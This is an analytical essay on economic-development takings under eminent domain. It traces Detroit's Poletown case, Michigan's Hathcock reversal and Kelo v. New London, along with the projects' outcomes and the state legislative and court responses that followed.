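In 1981, Detroit took the homes in its Poletown neighborhood because General Motors wanted the land for a car factory. The city justified this by the jobs and taxes the factory would bring, and never claimed that the neighborhood was a slum. Lawyers call this an economic-development taking, meaning that the property does no harm and the government relies entirely on the benefits of its next use. Michigan's highest court approved the taking, but overruled that decision in 2004 and set out three situations in which a private company may receive condemned land.

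### The factory and the neighborhood

In the spring of 1980, General Motors told Detroit that it would close two aging plants in the city in 1983. It offered to build a replacement there if the city could find a suitable site. The company wanted a rectangle of 450 to 500 acres with access to a freeway and a long-haul railroad, and it wanted the title by May 1, 1981. Detroit studied nine sites, and only a 465-acre tract on the border with the smaller city of Hamtramck met these requirements. The tract's residents were mostly retired and largely Polish American.

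The opinions in *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1981) show how little bargaining power the city had with General Motors. Unemployment in Detroit was 18 percent, and almost 30 percent among Black residents. Officials expected to lose 6,150 jobs if the company left. They agreed to sell it the site for $18,000 an acre, or a little over $8 million, although buying the properties, moving the residents, demolishing the buildings and preparing the land would cost the public about $200 million. The company also asked for 12 years of the largest tax reduction that state law allowed.

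The plan called for moving 3,438 people. The city later counted more than 4,200, according to *Overcoming Poletown* (Somin, 2004). The Mackinac Center, a Michigan policy group that opposed the decision, lists 1,300 homes, 140 businesses, six churches and a hospital among the condemned properties.

A neighborhood association and several residents sued. The court heard the case on March 3, 1981, and ruled 5–2 for the city ten days later.

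### A benefit large enough to count

The residents argued that the constitution allowed takings for a public *use*, which meant more than a public *purpose*. The majority replied that Michigan law had long treated the two terms as interchangeable. The legislature had declared in a 1974 statute that fighting unemployment and helping industry were essential public purposes, and the majority cited *Berman* as a reason to defer to that declaration.

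But the majority did not want to approve every taking that might create a few jobs. It wrote that when a taking favors a particular company, judges must use "heightened scrutiny" to check that the public is the main beneficiary, and that the public benefit must be "clear and significant". The majority thought Detroit had met this test, and it called the gain to General Motors "merely incidental".

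Justice Fitzgerald disagreed. He thought the public benefit in Poletown was a by-product of the private one. When a city clears a slum, the public gets what it wanted as soon as the slum is gone, and the resale of the land is incidental. In Poletown, the public would gain nothing until General Motors had built a factory and hired workers. Since any business produces some benefit of this kind, Fitzgerald warned, no home, shop or factory was safe from another private owner who would put the land to a "higher" use. He added that most voters share the burden when a city subsidizes a factory from taxes, and they can object, while condemning a neighborhood puts the burden on a few people who may have little political influence.

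Justice Ryan, the other dissenter, was more troubled by who had made the decisions. General Motors had set the shape of the site, the price and the deadline, and the city had used its power to meet them. Eminent domain belongs to the sovereign, but in this case, Ryan wrote, "one is left to wonder who the sovereign is." He did not consider the company a villain, since it owed its shareholders a profit.

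Fitzgerald exaggerated slightly when he said there was virtually no limit left, because a small project could still fail the majority's test. A company could therefore improve its chances by asking for more land and promising more jobs. Somin recounts that Michigan judges later refused to let a city take two parcels so that a car dealership could expand, and stopped the taking of two apartment complexes for the benefit of a cable television company. Yet in 1989 an appeals court upheld the taking of 380 acres for a Chrysler plant, even though its judges considered both that taking and Poletown abuses of eminent domain.

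### What the factory delivered

The factory opened in 1985, two years late. It employed no more than 2,500 people in 1988. In 1998, at the height of an economic boom, it employed 3,600, less than 60 percent of the promised 6,150.

Somin, who had co-written a brief urging the court to overrule Poletown, argues that the project probably did the people of Detroit more harm than good. His estimate of the jobs lost depends on how many businesses the city displaced. One source puts the number at 600, of which about 350 closed or left Detroit. If those 350 employed an average of seven people each, the city lost roughly as many jobs as the factory provided in 1988. Other sources put the number displaced at around 150. If the same share of those closed or left, they would have needed nearly 30 employees each to account for the same loss, which is much less likely. Somin acknowledges the problem, but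 points out that the old jobs disappeared at once, while the new ones came four years later, and that the churches, schools and hospital had employed people too.

The promised 6,150 jobs are also a misleading baseline. General Motors was going to close its old plants anyway, so without the new factory Detroit might have had no jobs from the company at all. Compared with that, even 2,500 jobs was a substantial gain for the city. Federal and state money also covered about $180 million of the original $203 million budget, although roughly half of that money came as loans. The gain for the country as a whole is less clear, because if General Motors would otherwise have built the same factory in another state, the taking only changed where the jobs were.

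General Motors has since converted the factory to make electric vehicles and renamed it Factory Zero. The plant reopened in 2021 and cost $2.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *GM Cancels Next-Gen Electric Trucks as 1,300 Laid-Off Workers Return*. Demand then fell short. The company sent home 3,400 workers there over the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *GM Temporarily Cuts 5,500 Workers Amid EV Pressure* (2025). That October it cut one of the two shifts and permanently laid off about 1,200 people. It sent the remaining 1,300 home in March 2026 for a planned four weeks. They were still out of work in June, when Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reported that the company had installed about 50 robot arms.

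Ryan had warned in 1981 that nobody had guaranteed the jobs and that the factory might be fully automated within ten years. Full automation did not come that quickly, and the site has provided work, on and off, for four decades, longer than many redevelopment projects have. But as he predicted, managers set the number of jobs according to profit, and the city had no say.

### The business park by the airport

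Two decades after the Poletown decision, Wayne County, which includes Detroit, relied on it when planning a business park. The county had expanded its airport and used a federal grant to help buy about 500 acres nearby from owners who would suffer from the noise. The grant required the county to put this land to productive use. The county decided on the Pinnacle Project, a 1,300-acre park with offices for technology firms, a hotel and a conference center. An expert forecast that it would create 30,000 jobs and bring in $350 million in tax revenue.

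Most of the owners sold voluntarily. In 2001 the county went to court to condemn the last 19 parcels, which made up about 2 percent of the site, according to the Michigan Municipal League's *Legal Defense Fund Top 25*. Their owners objected that the park would benefit private firms more than the public, though they did not deny that the public would benefit.

In *County of Wayne v Edward Hathcock* (2004), the court agreed that the park served a public purpose and that a state statute authorized the takings. But it ruled for the owners because it read "public use" in the state constitution more narrowly than "public purpose." Justice Young, who wrote the opinion, asked what someone versed in the law would have understood the phrase to mean in 1963, when voters adopted that constitution. He found that before Poletown the court had never let the government take land for a private company merely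 because the company's pursuit of profit would help the economy. In 1877, for example, it had rejected a law that let private mills condemn land, for much the same reason that the Illinois court later gave in the racetrack case.

Young also updated Fitzgerald's warning. He wrote that if owners keep their land only until the government decides that someone else would put it to "better use", any large store with plans to expand threatens them.

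All seven justices voted to overrule Poletown. Two of them would have let Wayne County finish its takings because it had already spent about $50 million in reliance on the old rule. The majority refused, and the 19 parcels stayed with their owners.

### When a private company may receive the land

Young held that condemned land could be transferred to a private company only if the project fit at least one of three situations in which Michigan courts had allowed this before. He took the three situations from Ryan's dissent.

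The most familiar situation is a project that could not exist without compulsion, which Young, quoting Ryan, called "public necessity of the extreme sort". A railroad needs a continuous strip of land. If one owner in its path holds out for fifty times the appraised value, construction stops, and if that owner gets the money, the neighbors will demand the same. Office parks do not need compulsion in this sense, because developers all over the country build them on land bought from willing sellers.

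Poletown is a harder case than the park. Ryan pointed out that nobody needs eminent domain to build a car factory, but General Motors might well have needed it to build one of that size inside Detroit, and the city had presented evidence that it had no other adequate site. Whether eminent domain was necessary therefore depends on whether the project is defined as a car factory or as this particular factory in this location. Somin notices the same ambiguity in Young's opinion and thinks it is better read as asking whether that *kind* of project requires eminent domain. Only that reading would limit takings much, since almost any taking becomes necessary once the project's description includes the land that the developer wants.

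A company may also receive land if it stays accountable to the public for how it uses the land. In 1954 the court let land be taken for an oil pipeline because the company had pledged to carry oil within the state, operated under the directions of a state commission, and could be held to both obligations. General Motors accepted no similar obligations. Its chairman wrote that the factory would employ about 6,000 people, but after the sale the company could do as it liked with the land.

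Detroit might have fixed this with a contract that guaranteed the jobs. Young complained that the county had no formal means of making firms in the business park continue to help the local economy. But a firm bound to employ 6,000 people might have to refuse labor-saving machinery, and Somin suggests this may be one reason courts have not insisted on such promises. Weaker promises are easy to obtain but may achieve little. When Maryland's Court of Appeals approved an industrial park in 1975, it relied partly on the control the county would keep, but that control covered things like safety, hazards and open space, and did not require anyone to provide jobs.

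The last situation depends on why the government chose the land. In 1951 the court let Detroit condemn blighted housing and resell the cleared lots to private buyers. The city had chosen the land because the housing endangered health and safety. Young, again following Ryan, called these dangers "facts of independent public significance". One way to apply this condition is to ask what the public would have if the new owner never built anything. In the 1951 case, the unfit housing would still have been gone. If General Motors had withdrawn after Poletown was demolished, Detroit would have had 465 empty acres and several thousand people to rehouse.

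### A principle or a list?

Justice Elizabeth Weaver agreed with Young about the result but thought his three categories belonged in a law journal rather than a court opinion. She preferred to ask whether the public would use or control the land. She also feared that officials would exploit the condition that land be chosen for public reasons, citing an attempt in Lakewood, Ohio, to treat the lack of a two-car garage as evidence of blight.

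Her criticism is partly right. Young derived the categories from what Michigan courts had approved before 1963, which doesn't show why such takings should be approved. Ryan came closer to a principle when he wrote that the private company's activity must have enough of a public character to count as governmental. He also said the three features together justified the takings for railroads, canals and highways, whereas Young made each one sufficient alone.

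This change matters because the three features serve different purposes. Necessity explains why the government must force a sale instead of leaving the company to bargain. Accountability gives the public some assurance that it will receive the benefit. The reason for choosing the land explains why these owners must give up their property when others keep theirs. A taking for a railroad can be justified on all three points. Slum clearance doesn't need continuing control because the public gets its benefit when the buildings come down. But if extreme necessity were enough by itself, a company whose factory could fit on only one site in the state could receive that land, close the factory a year later and owe the public nothing.

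A more defensible rule would allow a taking only if force is necessary and the public benefit comes from the taking itself or from obligations the government can enforce. Young's rule is looser, but it still excludes far more takings than a test based on economic growth would.

Michigan would not allow the taking of the house in the earlier example, whose lot would be worth more to an apartment builder, even if the surplus were $150 million. Builders regularly put up apartments without eminent domain, this builder would not be accountable to the public after the sale, and the only reason for choosing the lot is that the builder wants it. Under the Poletown test, a single house would probably be safe because the gain is too small to be "clear and significant", but a developer who asked for the whole neighborhood would have a better chance.

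Michigan's rule blocks some projects that would surely have done more good than harm, and a defender of Poletown can fairly ask why a railroad is a public necessity while 6,000 jobs in a city with 18 percent unemployment are not. Wayne County had to give up land it considered essential to a business park that was forecast to create 30,000 jobs. But that forecast was weaker than the one in Poletown, because the county had not yet found buyers for the land. In Poletown, a single company had described the factory it intended to build, and employment there still fell two-fifths short of the forecast in the factory's better years. Under Young's rule, judges do not have to decide whether they believe such forecasts.

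## Kelo v. New London: better use as a sufficient public purpose

The year after Michigan's highest court overruled *Poletown*, the US Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) that the federal Constitution, unlike Michigan's, does not forbid economic-development takings. The city wanted the land because it expected it to be put to a better use. It did not claim that the houses were slums or that a few landlords owned too much of the neighborhood.

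### The plan for Fort Trumbull

New London, a small port in southeastern Connecticut, had been declining for decades. In 1996 the federal government closed a naval research center in the Fort Trumbull neighborhood that had employed more than 1,500 people. In 1998, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's, and its population of just under 24,000 was the lowest since 1920.

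In February 1998 the drug company Pfizer announced plans to build a $300 million research facility beside Fort Trumbull. Officials had recently revived the New London Development Corporation, a private nonprofit that helped the city with economic planning. The corporation drew up a plan for 90 acres next to the Pfizer site, an area that contained about 115 private properties as well as the old naval land. The plan called for a waterfront hotel, shops, marinas, about 80 new homes, a riverside walk and at least 90,000 square feet of research offices. Officials projected that it would create more than 1,000 jobs.

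The city council approved the plan in January 2000 and let the corporation use eminent domain in the city's name. Most owners sold, but nine, who together owned 15 properties, refused. Susette Kelo had lived in her house since 1997. She had improved it a great deal and prized it for its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery was born in her house in 1918 and had lived there ever since. Nobody alleged that any of the 15 properties was in poor condition. Justice O'Connor noted in her dissent that the owners were not seeking a higher price and that none of them opposed new development in the area.

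Eleven of the properties stood on a parcel that the plan vaguely set aside to support the nearby state park or marina. The city's lawyer conceded the vagueness and suggested that the parcel might become parking. The other four stood on the parcel meant for offices, where a private social club was allowed to stay under the plan. A trial judge blocked the takings on the first parcel and allowed them on the second. Connecticut's supreme court then allowed all of them, with three justices dissenting.

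### Stevens's argument

Justice Stevens treated it as settled that the government may not take A's property solely to give it to B, but may take land for a railroad that must serve the public. New London's plan fell between these two cases. The public would have no right to use the offices, but the city was not trying to enrich a particular private party, since it adopted the plan before it knew who the developer and tenants would be. The trial judge and every Connecticut justice, including the dissenters, had found no evidence of an improper purpose.

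The rest of his argument has four premises:

1. "Public use" in the Fifth Amendment means public purpose, as the Court had held since the 1890s.
2. Courts should largely defer to legislatures about which purposes are public.
3. Economic development is a public purpose. Governments have long promoted it, and there is no principled way to distinguish it from the purposes the Court had already accepted.
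4. If a taking is part of a comprehensive plan, courts should judge the plan as a whole and not house by house.

It follows that if the plan for Fort Trumbull served a public purpose, so did taking Kelo's house.

Stevens relied mostly on *Berman* and *Midkiff* for the second and fourth premises. For the third, he also relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about trade secrets. Federal law let regulators use one pesticide maker's safety data when they reviewed a later applicant's product, provided that the later applicant paid for the data. The most direct beneficiaries were other pesticide companies, but the Court upheld the law because sparing them the cost of repeating the research would make the market more competitive.

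The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is weaker than Stevens made it sound. A city may undoubtedly promote growth by fixing roads or cutting taxes, but the older cases do not clearly settle whether it may do so by taking a house. The Utah farmer in *Clark v. Nash* needed a ditch across one particular neighbor's land. Stevens cited that case but let the city decide which lots its project needed, so he kept the broad purpose from the old cases without the necessity that had limited it.

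Stevens had a better answer to O'Connor's theory that a transfer to a private owner must end some harm. He pointed out that the clause refers to public *use*, which concerns what will happen on the property, not what was wrong with it before. O'Connor's theory also didn't fit the pesticide case, since the manufacturers' data had harmed nobody.

The owners also warned that, without a firm rule, a city could take A's property and give it to B solely because B would use it more productively and pay more taxes. Stevens replied that the case did not involve such a one-to-one transfer outside any plan. He said such a transfer would be unusual enough to raise a suspicion of a private purpose, and that courts could deal with it "if and when" it arose, but he did not say it would be unconstitutional. His suspicion was about the officials' motives, and he never explained why greater productivity would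 be an insufficient reason if their motives were good.

A plan can add value, because a hotel, a marina and a riverside walk may be worth more together than apart. But this is still a claim that the land would be more productive, applied to 90 acres rather than a single parcel.

Finally, the owners asked the Court to require a "reasonable certainty" that the public benefits would arrive. The Connecticut dissenters had wanted a similar requirement of clear and convincing evidence. Stevens refused, partly because *Midkiff* had kept such questions out of federal court. He also argued that construction cannot start until ownership of the land is settled, so a rule that postponed approval until success was assured would stop many good plans.

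That second reason rebuts a stricter requirement than the owners needed to propose. A judge could require a signed contract and a financed project without waiting for construction. New London had not secured a hotel or an office tenant. While the case was before the trial court, the corporation was still negotiating a 99-year lease with a developer, Corcoran Jennison, at a rent of $1 a year.

### Kennedy's signs of an honest taking

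Justice Anthony Kennedy, one of the five justices in the majority, joined Stevens's opinion but also wrote separately. He argued that even under rational-basis review, a court should strike down a taking if there is a clear showing that officials meant to favor a particular private party and that the public benefits are only incidental or a pretext. If an owner makes a plausible accusation of such favoritism, he wrote, the judge should examine the record but presume that the officials acted reasonably.

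The trial judge had done this in New London, hearing testimony from officials and company officers and reading their correspondence with one another. The state had committed a lot of money before most of the private beneficiaries were known. The corporation had reviewed several plans and picked its developer from a group of applicants. The judge concluded that the city was trying to take advantage of Pfizer's presence, and that helping Pfizer was not its main motive.

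Kennedy found four things reassuring:

- The city had a comprehensive plan, which responded to a serious citywide depression.
- Most of the private beneficiaries were unknown when the city made the plan.
- The city had followed elaborate procedures, which left a record for judges to review.
- The projected benefits were more than trivial.

Justice Kennedy added that courts might presume a narrower group of takings invalid if the risk of hidden favoritism was acute enough, but he declined to say which ones.

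Each of these signs makes a corrupt bargain somewhat harder to hide, but a city with a competent lawyer can arrange most of them. It can hire consultants, compare alternatives and hold hearings even after it has made its decision. New London's consultants evaluated six alternatives, but Planning Magazine's *‘Kelo’ Revisited* (2025) reports that the final version followed a blueprint that leaders of Pfizer and the development corporation had sketched in advance. The comparison of alternatives was therefore much weaker evidence of an open mind than it appeared at the time. The trial judge may still have been right about motive, because a city desperate for jobs might follow a large employer's wishes for the public's sake.

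### Why productivity sets no limit

O'Connor objected that nearly every lawful use of property has some side benefit for the public. If a forecast of such benefits is enough to make a taking public, she argued, the words "for public use" no longer exclude anything. She considered two limits the majority might still claim and thought neither would work.

A rule that a government may take property only to upgrade it would protect hardly any owners. Hardly any city wants to buy land to make it less valuable, and the majority had just said that judges should not second-guess the city's forecasts. Most owners could also put their property to some more profitable use, like the owner of the $250,000 house on the $400,000 lot. Someone who has found the most valuable use today may lose the rule's protection when rents rise next year.

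The other limit is motive. O'Connor thought Kennedy was asking judges to separate two inseparable aims, helping the developer and helping the public. In an economic-development taking, the city gets its jobs and taxes because the developer does well. An email in which the mayor promises to help the developer is therefore consistent with both an honest plan and a corrupt one. She also argued that motive shouldn't matter on the majority's own theory, because if side benefits make a taking public, they do so whatever the officials had in mind.

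Her first point about motive identifies a serious practical problem. Her second goes too far, because motive is useful evidence. Officials who have already chosen the winner have a reason to exaggerate the benefits, so judges should trust their forecasts less. It is also an abuse of public power to seize a house as a favor to a friend, even if the friend then hires people. But a test of motive restrains only dishonest officials. A council that sincerely believed its forecasts could still condemn any house in the city.

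A defender of the majority could say that the real limits on takings are that a city has to pay for what it takes and that voters can punish it for taking too much. Stevens made the point about payment in a footnote. Having to pay does discourage some foolish takings, but much less when the money comes from the state, as much of it did in New London.

Justice Thomas devoted the last part of his dissent to people whom the majority can safely ignore and whom voters protect poorly. He predicted that the losses would fall mostly on poor communities, which are less likely to put their land to "the highest and best social use" and have the least political power. He noted that 63 percent of the families of known race that urban renewal displaced between 1949 and 1963 were nonwhite. More than half of these nonwhite families had incomes low enough for public housing, but they could seldom get it.

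Part of this follows from arithmetic, even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose a developer could build something worth $12 million on either of two blocks, each with 20 houses. The houses sell for $100,000 each on one block and $400,000 each on the other. At market prices, the surplus is $10 million on the cheap block and $4 million on the expensive one, so an honest planner who wants the larger gain will choose the cheap block. Kennedy's first sign has the same effect, since a city in a serious depression can justify a taking more easily than a rich suburb can.

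Poor cities also need jobs more, and a rule that stopped them from assembling land might hurt the people Thomas wanted to protect. His figures come from slum clearance, so they give a reason to expect the same pattern in economic-development takings but are not direct evidence of it, although the arithmetic does not depend on that history.

### A motel, a rival and a failed plan

O'Connor wrote that nothing would now stop a state from replacing any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton. A city might want to do so because the new hotel would pay four times as much tax. If the city takes only the motel's lot and transfers it to a chain it has already chosen, Stevens would be suspicious and Kennedy would want to examine the record closely. If it first adopts a plan for the surrounding ten acres, adds a park and a new street, and then invites hotel chains to bid, both justices would probably uphold the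 taking, even though the motel's owner would lose the same business.

The example is also awkward for the dissenters. O'Connor accepted takings for private owners who make the property available to the public, and she listed stadiums among them. A hotel would also qualify, as it did under the old test of use by the public. Thomas would ask whether guests have a legal right to a room, but the Nevada court that approved a taking for a mine in 1876 thought the public had the same right to stay at an inn as to ride on a railroad. To block the Ritz-Carlton, the dissenters would have to add that the motel already served the public in the same way.

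A taking of a single lot for a named competitor should be the easiest kind to strike down, because there is no wider plan, the beneficiary is known from the start, and the public gain is likely to be small. The taking for the Illinois racetrack had most of these features, and a state court rejected it before *Kelo*. Under *Kelo*, though, these facts are only reasons for a federal judge to be suspicious. In Utica, New York, a development agency took an empty lot that a developer had under contract and gave it to a competitor for parking, according to Townhall's opinion column *Your Castle, Their Plans*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025, which left the developer without relief from the Court but did not decide whether the taking was proper.

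The rules differ most when a plan fails. Stevens considered a taking lawful if the city could rationally have believed in its plan when it took the land, and his opinion gives the owner no right to recover the property if the project is never built. Kennedy would reject benefits that looked implausible from the start. The Connecticut dissenters would have required the city to prove its forecast before taking the land, while O'Connor's rule would have forbidden the taking however good the forecast was.

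*Kelo's Legacy* (Independent Institute, 2026), an article critical of these takings, describes one such failure, in which North Carolina condemned dozens of homes and a church for an electric-car plant that the Vietnamese company VinFast never built. The state is suing the company to recover $80 million. A contract can protect the government's money in this way, but the former owners have still lost their homes. In Baltimore, residents of the Poppleton neighborhood are fighting the city's use of eminent domain after a developer failed to keep its promises. *The Baltimore attorney who won't give up on Poppleton* (Bologna, 2026) reported in November that their lawyer wants the Supreme Court to overturn *Kelo*.

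### What New London got

New London won its case, but the planned hotel was never built. Planetizen's *After Eminent Domain Decision, Disputed Project Goes Nowhere* (2005), citing the *New York Times*, reported that five months after the decision, contract disputes and doubts about money were delaying construction even on the cleared lots. It also reported that investors were wary of building on land that had become a symbol of property rights. Pfizer closed its campus in 2010, and the defense contractor Electric Boat now occupies the building.

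The city eventually abandoned the project. The law firm Fox Rothschild blamed the public reaction to the decision in its 2014 blog post *Kelo properties still vacant*, and noted that the mayor had apologized to the former owners. For years, only feral cats regularly used the condemned land, as Somin wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New London Gives $6.5 Million in Tax Breaks to Developer*.

Proposals for the peninsula failed or stalled. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a Pennsylvania firm wanted to build 104 apartments for $20 million. A Massachusetts builder bought four acres in 2022 for a hotel and another 104 apartments, but had not broken ground by early 2024. The Day's *With Fort Trumbull development planned out, what happens to the RCDA?* quoted the mayor as saying then that there was "nothing in the ground yet" at the projects planned for the peninsula. The state contributed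 to the problem by limiting the number of homes there to control flooding. It set the limit at 84 in 2000 and 104 in 2011, and did not raise it to 604 until the early 2020s.

The largest current plan is for 500 market-rate apartments and a 1,200-space garage. The Day's *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects* reported that a New Haven firm, RJ Development, bought the 6.28 acres for $500,001 in January 2023 and won approval that September. A year later the city council granted it almost $6.5 million in tax breaks over 20 years, about half the estimated cost of meeting the flood rules and dealing with contamination and other underground problems. The council expected the site to produce about $18 million in taxes over the same period. The developer expected to start construction in early 2025, according to the *RCDA Projects* page of the Renaissance City Development Association,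 the new name of the old development corporation.

Some of the 90 acres are in use. The state opened its park, and RJ Development finished about 200 apartments on Howard Street, on land that the EPA's *Howard Street Apartments* (2023) describes as stagnant for several decades. The Day's *Fort Trumbull development plan gets green light to start construction* (2022) places the apartments on one of the plan's original parcels. By September 2025 the city had also opened a $40 million community center with a gymnasium, an indoor track and a pool. According to the Renaissance City Development Association's *Parcel 3B* (2025), the center stands on parcel 3B, in the part of the plan once meant for offices. A city-owned recreation center is a public use even under Thomas's strict test, so New London could have taken land for one without winning *Kelo*.

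Kelo's pink house survives because supporters had it moved to another neighborhood. Kelo's old lot was still vacant when an eminent-domain lawyer visited in July 2025 (*Kelo site Ft Trumbull*, 2025).

### What a failed forecast proves

The empty lots are good evidence that these particular takings were a mistake. Somin argues that the region would almost certainly have been better off if the owners had stayed and kept paying property taxes, and that even a successful apartment project would not justify the original plan. The delay alone makes this plausible, because at 5 percent interest, a dollar of tax revenue that arrives 20 years late is worth about 38 cents.

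They are much weaker evidence against Stevens's rule. He claimed only that judges would be worse than the city at deciding whether the plan would succeed. If his rule allowed ten such plans and seven did well, it might raise a state's income even if Fort Trumbull was among the other three. The lawsuit and the public anger also contributed to the project's failure, but this is a limited excuse because a city that takes people's homes should expect both and include them in its forecast.

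Fort Trumbull is stronger evidence against Kennedy's signs, at least if they are meant to show that a project will work. New London's plan had all four, yet it produced neither the hotel nor the offices. Careful procedure makes corruption less likely, but the city's main mistake was relying on a company that could leave.

Judging the rule by its results requires looking at takings that succeeded as well as those that failed. The economists Ronit Levine and Gary Wagner examined every taking in New York City from 1990 to 2019, parcel by parcel. According to the Independent Institute, they found no evidence that the takings improved employment, business starts or property values. The study covers only one city, and a failure to find gains does not prove that there were none. Collins and Shester did find gains from urban renewal, though not from forced sales alone. The evidence gives little support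 for presuming that economic-development takings generally succeed, but it does not show that they usually fail.

O'Connor's objection does not depend on the project's failure. If Pfizer had stayed, the hotel had filled up and the city had collected all the revenue it hoped for, Kelo would still have lost a sound house because officials preferred another use for the land, and they could have used the same reasoning against the next owner.

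## How voters, legislatures and courts responded to Kelo

Justice Stevens emphasized in *Kelo* that states remained free to restrict takings further, and nearly all of them later did. *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*, by Levine-Schnur and Wagner, reports that in national and state surveys, 80 to 90 percent of respondents disagreed with the decision and 70 to 90 percent supported laws restricting eminent domain. Reason's *The Limits of Anti-Kelo Legislation* cites a 2005 poll in which 81 percent opposed the decision, with little difference by party, ideology or race.

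An exchange at oral argument had contributed to the anger. Justice O'Connor asked the city's lawyer, Wesley Horton, whether a city could replace a Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton to collect more tax, and Horton said yes. Claeys, Schleicher and Somin report in *Introduction to the Yale Journal on Regulation Symposium on the Twentieth Anniversary* that Horton does not regret the answer and thinks it helped the city win. But it also led to the most memorable line of O'Connor's dissent.

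When Kelo was decided, most people were hearing for the first time that "public use" placed few real restrictions on eminent domain. Specialists had less reason to be surprised because, as Sagalyn points out, scholars and officials had understood the term that way for more than 50 years.

### What the states changed

Voters in several states decided whether to limit eminent domain after *Kelo*. Berliner (2015), in *Looking Back Ten Years After Kelo*, lists constitutional amendments adopted in 2006 in Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Michigan, New Hampshire and North Dakota, and five more states amended their constitutions later. Oregon's voters passed a statute by initiative. Voters in California and Idaho rejected broader measures that would also have made governments pay for many new land-use rules.

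Sources differ on whether 45 or 47 states changed their law after Kelo. The lower figure counts only legislation. Berliner, who represented Susette Kelo, removes New Jersey from those 45 because its 2013 statute was presented as protecting owners but in her view did not. She then adds three states where the highest court increased protection: New Jersey, Oklahoma and, with mixed results, Hawaii. Her total of 47 excludes Arkansas, Massachusetts and New York.

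Berliner also sorted the reforms by type. A state can appear in more than one row.

| Reform | States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of public use | 30 | North Dakota excludes economic development |
| Narrower definition of blight | 25 | Georgia judges each property separately |
| Former owner's right to buy the land back | 11 | Nevada allows it if the land goes unused for five years |
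| Heavier burden of proof, or less deference to the government | 9 | Michigan requires clear and convincing evidence of blight |
| No transfer to a private party for ten years | 2 | Florida and Mississippi |

A few states changed the compensation or the procedure instead. Kansas still lets its legislature authorize economic-development takings but requires it to consider paying owners at least twice the market value. In Georgia, elected officials must approve a taking by an unelected body.

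The effect of a ban on takings for economic development depends largely on its exception for blight. Colorado forbids taking property for transfer to a private company for economic development, but still allows takings to clear blight. Under its urban renewal law, the conditions that count toward blight include a faulty lot layout and an inadequate street layout. Many healthy old neighborhoods have both. Colorado requires clear and convincing evidence of blight, but that does little to protect an owner when such conditions are easy to prove. A city that wants a neighborhood for a shopping center can therefore commission a blight study and proceed with the taking. Colorado also told judges not to defer to the government on public use, but its supreme court deferred anyway in 2019, according to *Arguing Kelo Then and Now* (Bullock and Berliner, 2025).

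Florida closed this route by forbidding the use of eminent domain to eliminate blight, so owners there do not have to dispute a consultant's assessment of their street. Under the state's constitution, only a law passed by three-fifths of each house can authorize a transfer of condemned property to a private party. These rules also prevent a Florida city from condemning dangerous housing and promptly reselling the cleared lots, as Detroit did in a project that Michigan's Supreme Court approved in 1951.

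### Why so many of the laws were weak

*The Limits of Backlash*, Ilya Somin's study of the response, attributes the weak laws largely to voters' ignorance of what the laws contained. Hardly any voters look up how their state defines blight, often in a separate statute, though they would need to do so to tell a strong reform from a weak one. A legislator can therefore please the public by voting for a ban while keeping the blight exception that developers want. A summary of this research, *Property, Popular Mobilization, and Protection for Constitutional Rights*, counted 35 legislatures that had passed reforms by then and classed 21 of the laws as largely symbolic. Only 13 percent of Americans knew whether their own state had passed an effective reform.

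In the published version, Somin (2009) argues that ignorance also explains why the anger came suddenly, after a decision that changed little, and why the laws that voters passed by referendum were much stronger than those that legislatures passed. The strength of the referendum laws fits the theory well if activists wrote them, since activists had no developers to placate.

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur instead blamed the political power of developers and a weak commitment to property rights. *Kelo Backlash Update* concedes that both matter, but asks how developers could have beaten such a large majority. I think developers' power and voters' ignorance are both needed to explain this, because developers have a motive to ask for a loophole and voters' ignorance lets them keep it. According to Levine-Schnur and Wagner, a 2009 study by López, Jewell and Campbell found that strong restrictions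 were more likely in states with more economic freedom, more valuable new housing and less racial and income inequality. Unless voters in those states were also better informed, ignorance cannot explain why some states passed strong laws and others did not.

Berliner is also much more impressed by the reforms than Somin is, partly because they count reforms differently. Berliner counts any state that improved an owner's position, while Somin asks whether a city could still carry out the same taking under another name.

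### New York without a reform

New York's legislature considered at least 17 bills after *Kelo* and enacted none, so New York City offers a rough test of what officials do when no new state law restrains them. In Levine-Schnur and Wagner's record of the city's takings, the likelihood of an economic-development taking fell by 90 percent after *Kelo*. The city kept using eminent domain about as often as before, for six or seven projects a year, but mostly for things like roads and schools.

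They conclude that public opposition was enough to change policy without a statute. That may be right, but *Kelo* did not necessarily cause the fall after 2005. As they acknowledge, the city may have finished most of its feasible renewal projects, or new historic districts may have blocked others. The figures do refute the prediction that the ruling would lead to many more such takings in the city.

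Berliner calls New York "by far the worst" state since *Kelo*, criticizing its courts for permitting takings for a basketball arena, for Columbia University's expansion and, on Long Island, for improvements to a golf course. This criticism is more compatible than it looks with the claim that New York City officials seldom use eminent domain. They could still use it against other owners, and their restraint does not protect owners elsewhere in the state.

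States with strict laws are probably not giving up much growth by limiting economic-development takings. Levine-Schnur and Wagner found no measurable gain from such takings in New York City, and no benefits to neighbors as far as 800 meters from the projects. They also cite a study by Kerekes and Stansel, which found no evidence that more economic-development takings raised a state's tax revenue and some evidence that revenue grew more slowly afterward. Neither study directly compared states that reformed their law with states that did not.

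### Norwood and the Louisiana port

Some state courts rejected *Kelo*'s reasoning. In *City of Norwood v. Horney* (2006), an Ohio city wanted to take a group of homes for a private development of apartments, offices and shops. It relied on a study, paid for by the developer, that called the neighborhood "deteriorating". Ohio's supreme court ruled unanimously for the owners, holding that economic benefit alone does not make a taking a public use under the state constitution. It also rejected "deteriorating" as a standard because the word was too vague and let officials speculate about what a neighborhood might become, which *Berman* had allowed.

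Oklahoma's court also ruled in 2006 that economic development is not a public use. *Property Rights Three Years After Kelo, Part II* observes that state courts were already moving in this direction before the backlash, and Michigan's court had overruled *Poletown* the year before *Kelo*, so the backlash may not explain these decisions.

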